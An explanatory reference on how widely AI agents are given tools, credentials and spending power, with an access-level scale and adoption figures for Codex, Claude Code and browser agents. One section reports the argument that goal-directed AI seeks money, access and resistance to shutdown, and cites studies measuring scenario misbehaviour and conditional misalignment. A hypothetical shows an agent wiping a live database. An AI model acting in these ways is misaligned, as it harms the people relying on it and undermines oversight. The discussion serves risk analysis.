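# How widely AI models are deployed with tools, credentials and money

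## What counts as a deployment with tools, credentials and resources, and why does their number matter?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a file system, in a loop. It takes an action, receives the result and produces the next action until it finishes the task. Most people first used language models as chatbots, which return text for the reader to act on. Since 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers have increasingly sold the same models as agents. Agents now edit software, operate browsers, work inside companies' record systems and, in some cases, spend money. A deployment consists of a model, the tools and permissions that someone has given it, and the people who oversee it. Most of what outsiders know about the number of deployments and what they can access comes from the companies that sell the models.

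### From chat model to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program called a harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with short descriptions, such as tools for running a command, opening a page or sending an email. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs that tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the longer conversation and produces either another tool call or a final answer. Nothing inside the model changes between steps, and the conversation is its only short-term memory.

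The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had earlier collected 211 definitions of the word from readers and, with a model's help, sorted them into 13 groups. Looser definitions are still in use. In October 2025 Willison found OpenAI telling the press that an agent is a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". The choice of definition affects any count of agents. A coding agent whose user approves every command runs tools in a loop but hardly works independently, so it is an agent under Willison's definition and a doubtful case under OpenAI's. Willison's definition is more useful here because an outsider can check whether a model has tools more easily than whether it is independent.

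*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines tools as functions that an agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Action tools are those that change something. What an agent can reach with a tool depends on the credentials it has, which are passwords, keys, tokens or logged-in sessions that let the holder act in a system as an authorised user. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a tool made for the purpose, supplies a browser and the Google login, or supplies access tokens along with a tool that runs code. A list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can reach. A browser with no logins reaches only the public web, but the same browser on the laptop of someone signed in to a payroll system can also reach the payroll.

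Missing credentials do hold agents up in practice. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used a model to classify the reasons why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work of its own accord. In 12% of cases, it stopped to request missing credentials, tokens or access.

A resource is something an agent can use up or control, such as money, computing capacity, a physical installation or other agents. A login to a company's cloud account gives an agent computing capacity, which the provider bills to the company, while a login to its internal wiki gives it no resource. A sandbox is a closed workspace, typically a temporary copy of some files on an isolated machine, where an agent's actions cannot affect anything outside. If an agent deletes every file in a sandbox, its owner loses only a few minutes. Whether a sandbox is actually closed depends on how engineers set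 it up, and one that isn't closed calls for the same caution as a live system.

### Five levels of access

This reference compares deployments using its own scale, shown below. Companies do not publish their figures on this scale, so placing a published figure on it takes some judgement. The example at every level is a company asking the same model about supplier invoices it has not paid.

| Access level | What the model has | What it does about the invoices |
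|---|---|---|
| 0 | Text only | Explains what "payable within 30 days" means and drafts a letter to a supplier from details the clerk types in |
| 1 | Outside data, to read | Searches the ledger and the inbox and lists the overdue invoices |
| 2 | Tools that act in a sandbox | Matches invoices to orders on a copy of the ledger and builds a payment file that no bank receives |
| 3 | Credentials to act in live systems | Corrects the real ledger, emails suppliers from the company's address and queues payments for a person to release |
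| 4 | Command of money, infrastructure or other agents, with little review | Releases the payments itself up to a set limit, while a manager looks at the monthly total |

Suppose one invoice is a forgery with a fraudster's bank details on it, and the model fails to spot this. At levels 0 and 1 the result is a wrong sentence on a screen, which the clerk may or may not notice. At level 2 it is a wrong line in a file that is not sent anywhere. At level 3 the agent overwrites the supplier's bank details in the real ledger, and the person who releases next week's payments trusts the ledger and pays the fraudster. At level 4 the money goes out the same day, and nobody checks the payment until the end of the month. Levels 3 and 4 are the high-leverage deployments, because there the same mistake by the same model changes real records or payments.

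The scale has several limitations. It ranks agents by what they can change, so an agent that only reads patients' records is at level 1, although a leak of those records could do serious harm. Only level 4 includes supervision in its definition, because a person who must release the money each time still controls it. Coding agents are hard to place because the same product can be at level 2 in an isolated workspace and at level 3 once it sends changes to a company's live code with the developer's own login. Level 3 also covers actions that differ greatly in seriousness. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for governing agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, treats committing changes to a code repository as reversible, since the repository keeps the earlier version, but treats generating and executing control commands for a chemical process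 as irreversible.

### Capability, access and supervision

A model's capabilities, the access it has been given, and how much it does without supervision are separate matters, though discussions of "autonomous AI" often treat them as one. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish access from supervision using the example of an agent that can call only a calculator. If it runs unsupervised in the background all day, it has a great deal of autonomy but almost no power to do anything. An agent with many tools that consults its user before acting is the opposite case. They illustrate this by keeping the model, tools, computer and request (a question about the economic effects of generative AI) the same and varying only the user's role. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help, and at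 the highest, the user only observes. The invoice example also keeps the model fixed, but varies its access.

Zheng and colleagues separate an agent's capability from its authority, much as organisations do with staff, who may be able to do a job and still need approval before doing it. Reviewers first rate the agent's technical ability, which sets a ceiling on its authority. They then choose a level at or below that ceiling, based on the possible damage, whether the company can reverse it and who would answer for it. Zheng and colleagues applied this method to a data-engineering agent already in use, rated its ability high and deliberately gave it less authority than that rating allowed.

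Anthropic's figures suggest that users, too, often allow less than a model could manage. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of finishing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes before the agent finished, asked something or was interrupted. Anthropic calls the gap a "deployment overhang", but warns that the first number measures human working time and the second elapsed machine time, so the size of the gap should be given little weight.

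Researchers have not settled on a way to measure these deployments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard method for classifying how autonomous an agent is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, most evaluations of autonomy still rest on capability benchmarks. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead inspect the code that runs an agent and score the agent's impact and oversight separately. A high benchmark score is not evidence that anyone has given the model credentials.

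### Why breadth matters

Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on the goals of AI systems. A system that plans towards an outcome has reason to acquire money, computing power and access, and to prevent its own shutdown, because these help achieve almost any outcome. If its makers did not intend that outcome, the system ends up working against them. This requires the system to pursue its goal steadily enough to carry out a plan.

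A common doubt is whether a model's goals are that steady. A chat model plays a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next, and it is not obvious that one goal runs through both. The sceptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* challenges the assumption that training gives a model preferences which hold regardless of context. It uses the comparison of an ant infected by a parasite. The ant forages for its own benefit, but at night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and the parasite can complete its life cycle. Each of these behaviours has a purpose, but no single purpose explains everything the ant does over a whole day.

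The argument can survive this objection if it makes a weaker claim. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, says that what matters for safety is how an AI behaves on "dangerous inputs", meaning those that make options for rogue behaviour available and that the AI in fact meets. A model may behave inconsistently across poems, homework and role-play, and the argument still applies to it if it consistently pursues some unintended end whenever it holds a company's credentials and has a long task to do. There is some reason to look for consistency in those settings. Even the sceptical essay accepts that developers train models to push towards a user's goal and get round obstacles on the way, which is what a buyer wants from an agent.

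How much actual use the argument covers depends on how models are deployed. If high-leverage settings are rare, it covers little, and a regulator could in principle list the deployments concerned and inspect them one at a time. If they are the default, it covers most use, and inspecting each deployment would mean inspecting ordinary offices. Zheng and colleagues, all staff of one company, expect most real applications to stay at levels where a person executes, instructs or supervises. Even if they are right, high-leverage settings could still be common, because their supervised level already lets an agent act in live systems.

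Experiments give some support to the idea that the setting matters. *AM-Bench* (2026) varies whether a scenario contains a threat and an opportunity to misbehave. Misbehaviour was close to zero when both were absent. When both were present, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. Access gives models opportunity, which therefore seems to matter a good deal for some models and very little for others. The scenarios are artificial, and the rates do not measure how often real deployments combine the two conditions.

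A model's good behavior in chat may also fail to carry over to its work as an agent. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an educational justification gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added a classroom framing like that of the training data, the rate of misaligned answers rose on some of the same questions. GPT-4o trained the same way showed no comparable rise. The finding is a reason to test agents in the settings where they work, but it is weak evidence about how commercial models behave there, because the researchers deliberately trained these models on bad examples.

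### Number and depth

A count of deployments can mislead, because one agent with access to critical infrastructure may matter more than a million agents in sandboxes. The expected yearly harm is roughly the sum of n × p × d over the five access levels, where n is the number of deployments at a level, p is the yearly chance that a given deployment does something harmful, and d is the damage if it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million sandboxed agents each have a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that wastes $10 of someone's time. The expected cost is $10,000 a year. If a single agent that controls part of a power grid has the same chance of causing a blackout that costs $10 billion, the expected cost is $10 million a year, a thousand times as much. Nobody has good estimates of p or d, but the number of agents alone would not be a sufficient measure under any plausible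 figures.

The number of deployments also matters because they are not independent of one another. Many agents run on the same few models, and Stein points out that a fault in one widely used model reaches every agent built on it, so a single bad update could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure at once. This correlation leaves the average in the formula unchanged but raises the chance of a very bad year, and simultaneous failures may do more damage than the same failures spread out. Stein gives the example of many financial agents withdrawing deposits together and starting a bank run, although each withdrawal would be harmless alone. Stein also says that structural risks like this one are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised.

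The deployments that give models the most power are also the hardest to see in published data. Anthropic cautions that reassuring averages can hide extreme cases, and its privacy rules exclude any kind of task that only a small number of customers perform. Those rules would tend to exclude an unusual agent with unusual powers.

### The starting point in 2024

In late 2024, agents that could change things were a minority even among developers. Stein's data begin in November of that year and cover public tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common open standard by which developers offer tools to agents. Action tools then made up 27% of use, and the rest only read or analysed. This figure estimates use from downloads, so it excludes private tools and may count tools that were downloaded but never run. Enthusiasts were still building the connections to everyday applications. An unofficial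 MCP tool for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, while Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own chat applications only in April and August 2025. Four kinds of agent account for most of the change since then: coding agents, which read, write and run software; computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop as a person would; agents that organisations run inside their own systems; and agents with spending authority, which can commit someone's money.

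## How far have coding agents spread since 2024?

### From autocomplete to agents

Programmers were among the first to use language models inside their working tools. In 2021 Microsoft's GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code as the programmer typed. The programmer could press a key to accept a suggestion or ignore it. A tool like this reads the open files and changes nothing by itself, which puts it at access level 1.

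The main coding products became agents within about six months. Cursor, a code editor built around language models, gained an agent mode in November 2024. GitHub began previewing one for Copilot in February 2025. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code the same month and opened it to the general public in May, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage data.

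A programmer using autocomplete to fix a failing test finds the faulty function herself, starts to retype it and accepts a suggestion. With an agent, she types a one-line request. The agent runs the test, reads the error message, searches the project for the function, edits it and runs the test again, repeating this until the test passes or it gives up. It may then save the change to the project's history (a commit) and propose that colleagues include it in the main version of the code (a pull request).

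The products have since spread beyond code, so counts of Codex users in 2026 no longer cover only programmers. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI launched a Codex desktop application, which people downloaded more than a million times in its first week, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex Users More Than Tripled Since Beginning of 2026* (2026). In April Codex added image generation and the ability to operate a computer, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*. Plugins for particular office jobs followed in June, according to *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which also carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI counts it together with Codex as its agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026).

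### What a coding agent can reach

On a developer's own computer, a coding agent normally runs under the developer's user account, so the operating system gives it the same permissions. Unless somebody adds a restriction, the agent can open, change or delete any file that the developer can, including files unrelated to the project.

A coding agent's most powerful tool is the shell, the program in which developers type commands, because it can start any other program on the machine. An agent with a shell can install software, call a web service, copy a file to a remote server or start a second agent, but the shell appears as a single entry in its list of tools. The agent can use the network connection to look up documentation and download packages, and also to send data out.

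Credentials let a coding agent act on systems beyond the developer's computer. That computer usually holds a key for sending commits to GitHub, often a token for the company's cloud provider, and sometimes a database password in a settings file. The agent can use a key without reading it. When it runs the command that sends commits, the command finds the stored key, and GitHub accepts the change as the developer's own.

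Suppose the failing test needs a database. The agent reads the settings file, finds an address and a password, connects, and clears the tables so the test can start fresh. A careful programmer might do the same with a practice database. But if the address belongs to the company's real database, the agent has deleted its customers' records. With a cloud token, it could also run up the company's server bill.

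### The Codex series

Codex has the fullest public series of user counts, and all of it appears to come from OpenAI. The company published the June figure in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). It gave other figures to reporters, including those of Fortune (2026), and its staff posted others on X, including the latest one, which Huxiu reported in *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). A weekly active user is normally anyone who used the product at least once that week, so someone who tried a single task counts the same as someone who runs agents all day.

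| Date in 2026 | Weekly active users | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 600,000 | Codex | Huxiu |
| 4 March | over 1.6 million | Codex | Fortune |
| April | 3 million, then 4 million two weeks later | Codex | Neowin |
| 2 June | over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
| About 21 August | over 20 million | Codex, probably with ChatGPT Work | Huxiu |

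The early figures are not fully consistent. On 16 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that weekly users had more than tripled since the start of the year. Tripling 600,000 would give 1.8 million, more than the company was claiming two weeks later, so the starting figure was probably nearer half a million. Huxiu's June article also puts Codex below 1 million users for the whole first quarter, which contradicts the figure OpenAI gave Fortune. These discrepancies do not change the overall trend much, and the number of users doubled roughly every seven weeks between January and June.

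From July onwards the series measures something broader. The August figure comes from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI and wrote that Codex alone had passed 20 million users. CNBC obtained internal data showing about 20 million users for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. Both could be true only if nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT Work also uses Codex. It seems more likely that Sottiaux was using "Codex" to mean both products, which people can now reach through ChatGPT, and it is safer to read the 20 million as covering both. How many of those users write software is unknown.

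OpenAI does not seem to have released a newer count by early December 2026. The next one may be even harder to compare, because the company plans to fold ChatGPT Work into ordinary chat while keeping Codex separate in its desktop application, as Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions* reported in November. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Twenty million is about one in sixty of the weekly users, and could be close to a fifth of the subscribers if most Codex users pay, which OpenAI has not said.

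### Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor

No comparable series exists for Claude Code. The only absolute user count that seems to be public is 115,000 developers in July 2025, which PPC Land reported along with an estimate of $130 million in yearly revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that weekly users had doubled since 1 January, but did not give the number. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its stock-market listing gives no count of active users either, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a third-party page that collects public evidence about the product.

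Revenue is the next best guide. Claude Code's annualized sales were about $2.5 billion in February 2026, over $6 billion at the end of March, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion in June, according to Huxiu's August article. But revenue also rises when each person spends more, so the number of users could have grown much less than revenue did. Amplifying, citing the prospectus, reports that people on Anthropic's enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about twenty times as much.

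According to Huxiu's June article, Codex had less than 25% of Claude Code's weekly users in the first quarter. If that was true when Codex had 600,000, Claude Code had more than 2.4 million. This is a rough guess at best, because the same passage gets the Codex figure for the quarter wrong. By the summer Codex was growing faster. TickerTrends, a data-tracking service that Huxiu cites, estimated that Codex grew 20.8% and Claude Code 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August. Huxiu's explanation is that Claude Code had already won over most of the developers who were easy to convert.

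Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use coding agents. Claude Code and Codex are both available through npm, a public library of software packages that publishes weekly download counts. In late April 2026 Claude Code's npm downloads fell from about 13 million a week to about 8 million because Anthropic had begun recommending other ways to install it. Amplifying found that Codex's daily downloads jumped 30- to 50-fold in the week from 30 April and then fell straight back, a pattern typical of automated systems fetching a new release.

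Microsoft reports growth for GitHub Copilot but not the starting figure. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the company said on its October earnings call that customers' use of credits for GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled. The nearly 50% quarterly rise in daily users reported the same week in Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* is for Microsoft's general Copilot application, which combines chat with several agents, not GitHub Copilot. Even a full count of GitHub Copilot users would mix people who use its agent with people who only accept suggestions as they type. Any count of Cursor users would have the same problem. Amplifying's sources put Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion a year in February 2026.

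### What outsiders can count

Researchers can measure the spread of coding agents without the vendors' help because most open-source software is on GitHub, where anyone can inspect a project's files and history. The largest effort is *Agentic Much?* (2026), by Robbes and colleagues, with its follow-up papers. The researchers look for traces that agents often leave, which include settings files, commits signed as co-author and pull requests in a recognisable form. They fetch each project's list of files, its pull requests since January 2025, and the file that lists what to leave out of its public history, where developers often name an agent's private settings.

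In mid-October 2025, between 15% and 19% of projects showed traces of coding agent use, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). By February 2026 the estimate had risen to between 22.2% and 28.7%, across more than 120,000 repositories, according to the research review in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that adoption among newly created projects was more than twice as high as in the October sample, which implies more than 30% even using the lowest October estimate.

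A project counts as an adopter after very little use. In the October sample, agents had co-authored only a handful of commits in some projects and most of the commits in others. The percentages therefore measure how many projects have used an agent, and are a poor guide to how much of the code agents wrote. The method also misses agents whose users switch off the signature, and the study of new projects found strong signs that it was not detecting everything. The sampling tool for new projects monitors only those that at least ten GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked, which filters out homework and abandoned experiments. Companies' private code is not measured, and it is unclear which way that biases the result.

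The measured share of work done by coding agents depends on the unit counted. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in early 2026 that Claude Code alone wrote 4% of all public commits on GitHub, double its share a month before. Amplifying examined 3,652 recent public pull requests in four batches, the last on 8 November 2026, and attributed 20.7% of them to Claude Code. These figures can't be compared to measure growth, because one counts commits, the other counts pull requests, and the samples are unrelated. Amplifying's sample is large enough that chance alone would move the share by only a percentage point or two. The bigger risk is that four short batches may not represent the rest of the year. The attribution also relies on a mark that a team can remove, and it can credit Claude for code that a person largely wrote.

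Amplifying counted 3.2 million public commits with Claude's signature in the week to 8 November. It also found 8,630 people behind 12,599 recent pull requests, or about one and a half each, which suggests that the activity comes from many ordinary users rather than a few automated accounts. *Who Finishes the Job?* uses a dataset called AIDev, which contains nearly a million pull requests made by agents in 2025 across more than 100,000 repositories.

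There is much less evidence from inside companies. A study at the software company Atlassian, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, describes a pilot in which an agent worked on over 600 real work items in one month and people reviewed the results. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote about 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, but an AI developer is not a typical employer.

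The survey evidence is thin by comparison. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and Cornell University asked 99 professional developers in January 2026 which tools they used, and 58 named Claude Code, 53 GitHub Copilot and 51 Cursor, according to UncoverAlpha's *Anthropic's Claude Code is having its "ChatGPT" moment* (2026), an investment newsletter. Twenty-nine used several agents at once. With 99 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even for a random sample. The three products had similar numbers of users among these developers. But the figures don't distinguish Copilot and Cursor users who use the agent mode from those who still use autocomplete, so they can't be used to determine what share of programmers has adopted coding agents.

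### Beyond programmers

Office workers started using coding agents before vendors designed anything for them. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, January 2026) describes how people who had never written code used Claude Code to book theatre tickets and file their taxes. An agent that can run commands and edit files is useful for any job a computer can do with files, and its user doesn't need to look at the code it writes.

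According to OpenAI's June figures, knowledge workers, meaning people who work mainly with information and are not developers, made up about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users, or about 1 million people. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. The group was still small compared with its potential size, since the United States alone has about 72 million such workers. Another 5% or so of users used Codex for personal purposes such as hobbies, learning and household finance.

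*The Next Era of Knowledge Work*, the report behind these figures, breaks down what the knowledge workers do with Codex, and Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* gives the details. In a given week, 72% of them use it to produce documents such as reports, contracts and spreadsheets, 47% for engineering operations, 46% to write software, 42% to manage applications and 41% for research. Product managers build their own dashboards, and designers produce working prototypes without a developer. Data analysis was the fastest-growing use, at 110% a week, a rate that cannot last long and mostly reflects how few people were doing it before.

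What coding agents read or change varies a good deal from case to case. The company GroundVue uses Codex mainly to read scattered records of public meetings from roughly 90,000 government bodies and reorganise them into a searchable collection. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University, has Codex write scripts that update the assignments, calendars and announcements his students see in the system they use. He estimates that this saves him four to five hours a week.

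Johnston and colleagues found that active users of Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside its original audience of software developers. In India, weekly users had grown 27-fold since January, and more than a quarter of requests had nothing to do with coding, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI Codex usage in India surges 27-fold since start of 2026* (2026). Use by non-developers grew 137-fold, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, warns that every metric comes from OpenAI. Johnston's team includes academics, but it used OpenAI's data, and two of the academics were paid contractors of the company. Multiples like these start from very small numbers, so the 20% share is more informative, though it comes from the same source.

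Users are also giving agents more work at a time. About half of Codex users had more than one task running at once on a given day in June, up from less than a third in mid-April. Over 10% managed three or more agents at some point each week. Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

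In September 2026 Microsoft added a tool called Code to its Copilot application that lets office workers build an app or a dashboard by describing it, according to Insider Monkey's *Microsoft (MSFT) Puts GitHub’s Coding Engine Inside the App*.

### Level 2 or level 3?

One can reasonably argue that the typical coding deployment belongs at level 2. Programmers work on a copy of the code, and nothing an agent does to that copy reaches anyone else until somebody sends it on. Most mistakes in the code are easy to undo using the project's history. Vendors are also limiting what agents can reach. Fortune reports that Anthropic runs Cowork, its version of Claude Code for office work, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). Mint reports that Codex and Claude Code are adopting a Microsoft scheme that keeps agents within secure boundaries on a Windows machine. Many coding agents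 can also work in a sandbox on the vendor's servers, away from the developer's own files and keys.

These safeguards cover only some of what an agent can change. Anthropic added deletion protection to Cowork after a user accidentally removed files, so the agent was working on files the user cared about, whether or not it ran in a virtual machine. Version control does not protect a database, a cloud account or a folder outside the project.

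The case for level 3 starts with the ordinary installation, in which the agent runs under the developer's account and can reach the developer's keys. On GitHub, agents' work is regularly merged into the shared version of a project. In the eight weeks to 25 October 2026, Amplifying counted 10.6 million public pull requests by Claude Code, of which projects merged 9.7 million, or 91%. Sending code to GitHub requires a credential, and merging changes what other people download and run. Many of these projects are presumably small personal ones where little depends on the result, but they are live systems under this reference's definition. The same installation on a company laptop would give the agent access to the company's code in the same way.

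On balance, the usual deployment on a developer's own machine belongs at level 3. Most single actions in a session are level 2 actions on a local copy, but the scale rates agents by what they could change. Sessions in an isolated workspace stay at level 2. Office workers who have Codex draft a report are probably at level 2 or below, and those who let it manage an application are at level 3. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how its users divide between isolated workspaces and their own machines, so any estimate of the share of coding agents at level 3 is a judgement.

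## How far have agents that operate a browser or a whole computer spread?

Coding agents work on text such as files, commands and error messages. Most websites and office programs have screens made for people, and computer-use agents operate these with clicks and keystrokes. Vendors have launched such agents steadily since 2024, but people have adopted them more slowly than coding agents, and OpenAI has already withdrawn one of the best known.

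### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent runs in the same loop as any other agent, but each tool call is a click at a point on the screen, a line of typing or a keyboard shortcut, and the harness usually sends back a new screenshot. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, the harness waits three seconds after each action and stops the agent after 500 steps.

Some harnesses send the model the page's structure, either instead of a picture or along with one. The structure is a list of links, buttons and text fields that the browser builds from the page's code. The model can then pick a button by name without having to locate it on the screen, but it learns little from the list about anything the page draws as an image.

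One of the benchmark's tasks is to file an expense claim. The agent has to find the right account codes in the company's guidelines, the receipts in the user's email and the matching charges on a bank's website, copy the employee's details from an earlier claim, and fill in the form on an outdated portal. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user before submitting. Across the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task when it could make only one call per step.

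Agents given a screen do not always use it. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen. A computer-use agent with a shell is also a coding agent, so the two categories overlap more than you would guess from the product names.

### One browser, many logins

After a website checks a password, it normally stores a small token called a session cookie in the browser, which sends the cookie back with every later request. The site then treats whoever controls the browser as the user. An agent that controls the browser can therefore open accounts the user is still logged in to, such as a mailbox, a bank account or an employer's personnel system, without a password. Email is the most sensitive of these because many other sites let people reset a forgotten password by email.

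OpenAI's browser, Atlas, invited new users at its launch to import their saved passwords and browsing history, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

Vendors can avoid this by giving the agent its own browser. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deployed agents, ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers. It has only the logins that the user enters there.

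### Launches and withdrawals

Anthropic first offered computer use only to developers, and OpenAI only to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Wider releases followed in 2025.

| Product | Opened | To whom | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer-use tool | October 2024 | Developers, as a beta | Still in use in the June 2026 benchmark |
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | US subscribers paying $200 a month | ChatGPT Agent replaced it |
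| Perplexity's Comet | 9 July 2025 | Subscribers paying $200 a month, then everyone from 2 October | Still operating in September 2026 |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers | Lost most of its users within months |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | Everyone on macOS, but the agent only on paid plans | OpenAI scheduled its end for 9 August 2026 |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Paying Claude subscribers | Still on sale in mid-2026 |
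| ChatGPT Work | 9 July 2026 | Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, then Plus and Business within days | OpenAI plans to fold it into ordinary chat |

The clearest usage figures are for ChatGPT Agent, and they are poor. The Information reported that 4 million paying subscribers used it each week at its peak, around the launch, or about 11% of the 35 million paying at the time. A few months later, fewer than 1 million did. OpenAI had aimed for 10% of all weekly ChatGPT users, which would have been about 68 million people. These figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the project, so they call for some caution, though they are specific and unflattering to OpenAI. The same person said that people did not quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, the agent also had problems with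 speed, reliability and security, and OpenAI was turning to specialised agents, such as one for shopping research.

OpenAI discontinued its Atlas browser less than ten months after launching it. Atlas was meant to rival Google's Chrome and was built on the same open-source engine, Axios reported in *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). OpenAI promised versions for Windows and phones but never released them. James Sun of OpenAI's browser team said that asking people to change their browser had proved much harder than adding features to the one they already used, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*.

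OpenAI has ended Atlas as a separate product but kept its functions. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* describes their move into ChatGPT and Codex. According to BGR, the replacements are a browser inside the ChatGPT application that works with password managers, a separate cloud browser for agents, and a Chrome extension that puts the agent in the browser where people already have their logins.

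Other companies have had mixed results. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, chose Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Comet, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Manus as the leading commercial products. It left out Google's Project Mariner, which was still in beta and could not complete the study's tasks.

In 2026 vendors turned to agents that work across the whole desktop. ChatGPT Work can operate desktop programs, connect to services such as Slack and Google Drive, and run tasks on a schedule, according to The Next Web. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, drew wide attention early in the year. Computer use is now one feature among several and no longer has its own user count. OpenAI counts Codex and ChatGPT Work users together, so its figure does not show how many people have ever let the agent control a screen.

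### The AI Agent Index

Another way to measure the spread of agents is to count products instead of users. The first *AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of deployed agents, came out in February 2025. The second edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers products available at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to be able to change things on a computer, make at least three tool calls in a row without help and handle general tasks. It also needed a prominent developer or substantial public interest. The researchers chose 30 agents from 95 candidates and collected 45 pieces of information on each.

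Five of the 30 agents are browser-based, a category that also includes agents that run directly on a desktop or phone. Another 12 are chat applications with tools, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents. The count of five understates how many can operate a browser or computer, because the researchers classed ChatGPT Agent as a chat application. Vendors advertise that 7 of the 30 can operate a browser or graphical interface, for jobs such as filling in forms and booking.

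These counts can't show growth since the first edition, because the second has much stricter entry rules and fewer systems. They also give a product with a few thousand users the same weight as ChatGPT.

### Who used Comet, and for what

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what people do with these agents. Yang is at Harvard University, and his five co-authors work at Perplexity, which supplied the data. The study covers millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries, from everyone who used Comet on a desktop computer between 9 July and 22 October 2025, except business and government customers, people who had opted out of data retention and a few smaller groups. The researchers inferred the occupations of a random sample of 100,000 users, and classified the requests of a second random sample of 100,000 people who had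 used the agent.

A query counted as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application such as a calendar. Web searches did not count, because they only fetch information. The totals cover all use of Comet, and the study mostly gives shares, so it is unclear how many of Comet's millions of users used the agent.

Early users made a disproportionate share of agentic queries. People with access from the first day were 4.3% of users and made 18.9% of agentic queries, while those who joined after the general opening on 2 October were 67.4% of users and made 32.7%. Yang and colleagues calculate that the first group made nine times as many agentic queries per person as the last. The first group had about fifteen weeks to use the agent before the data ended and the last had three, which accounts for a factor of about five. Many in the first group were also paying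 $200 a month, so they were probably unusually keen from the start.

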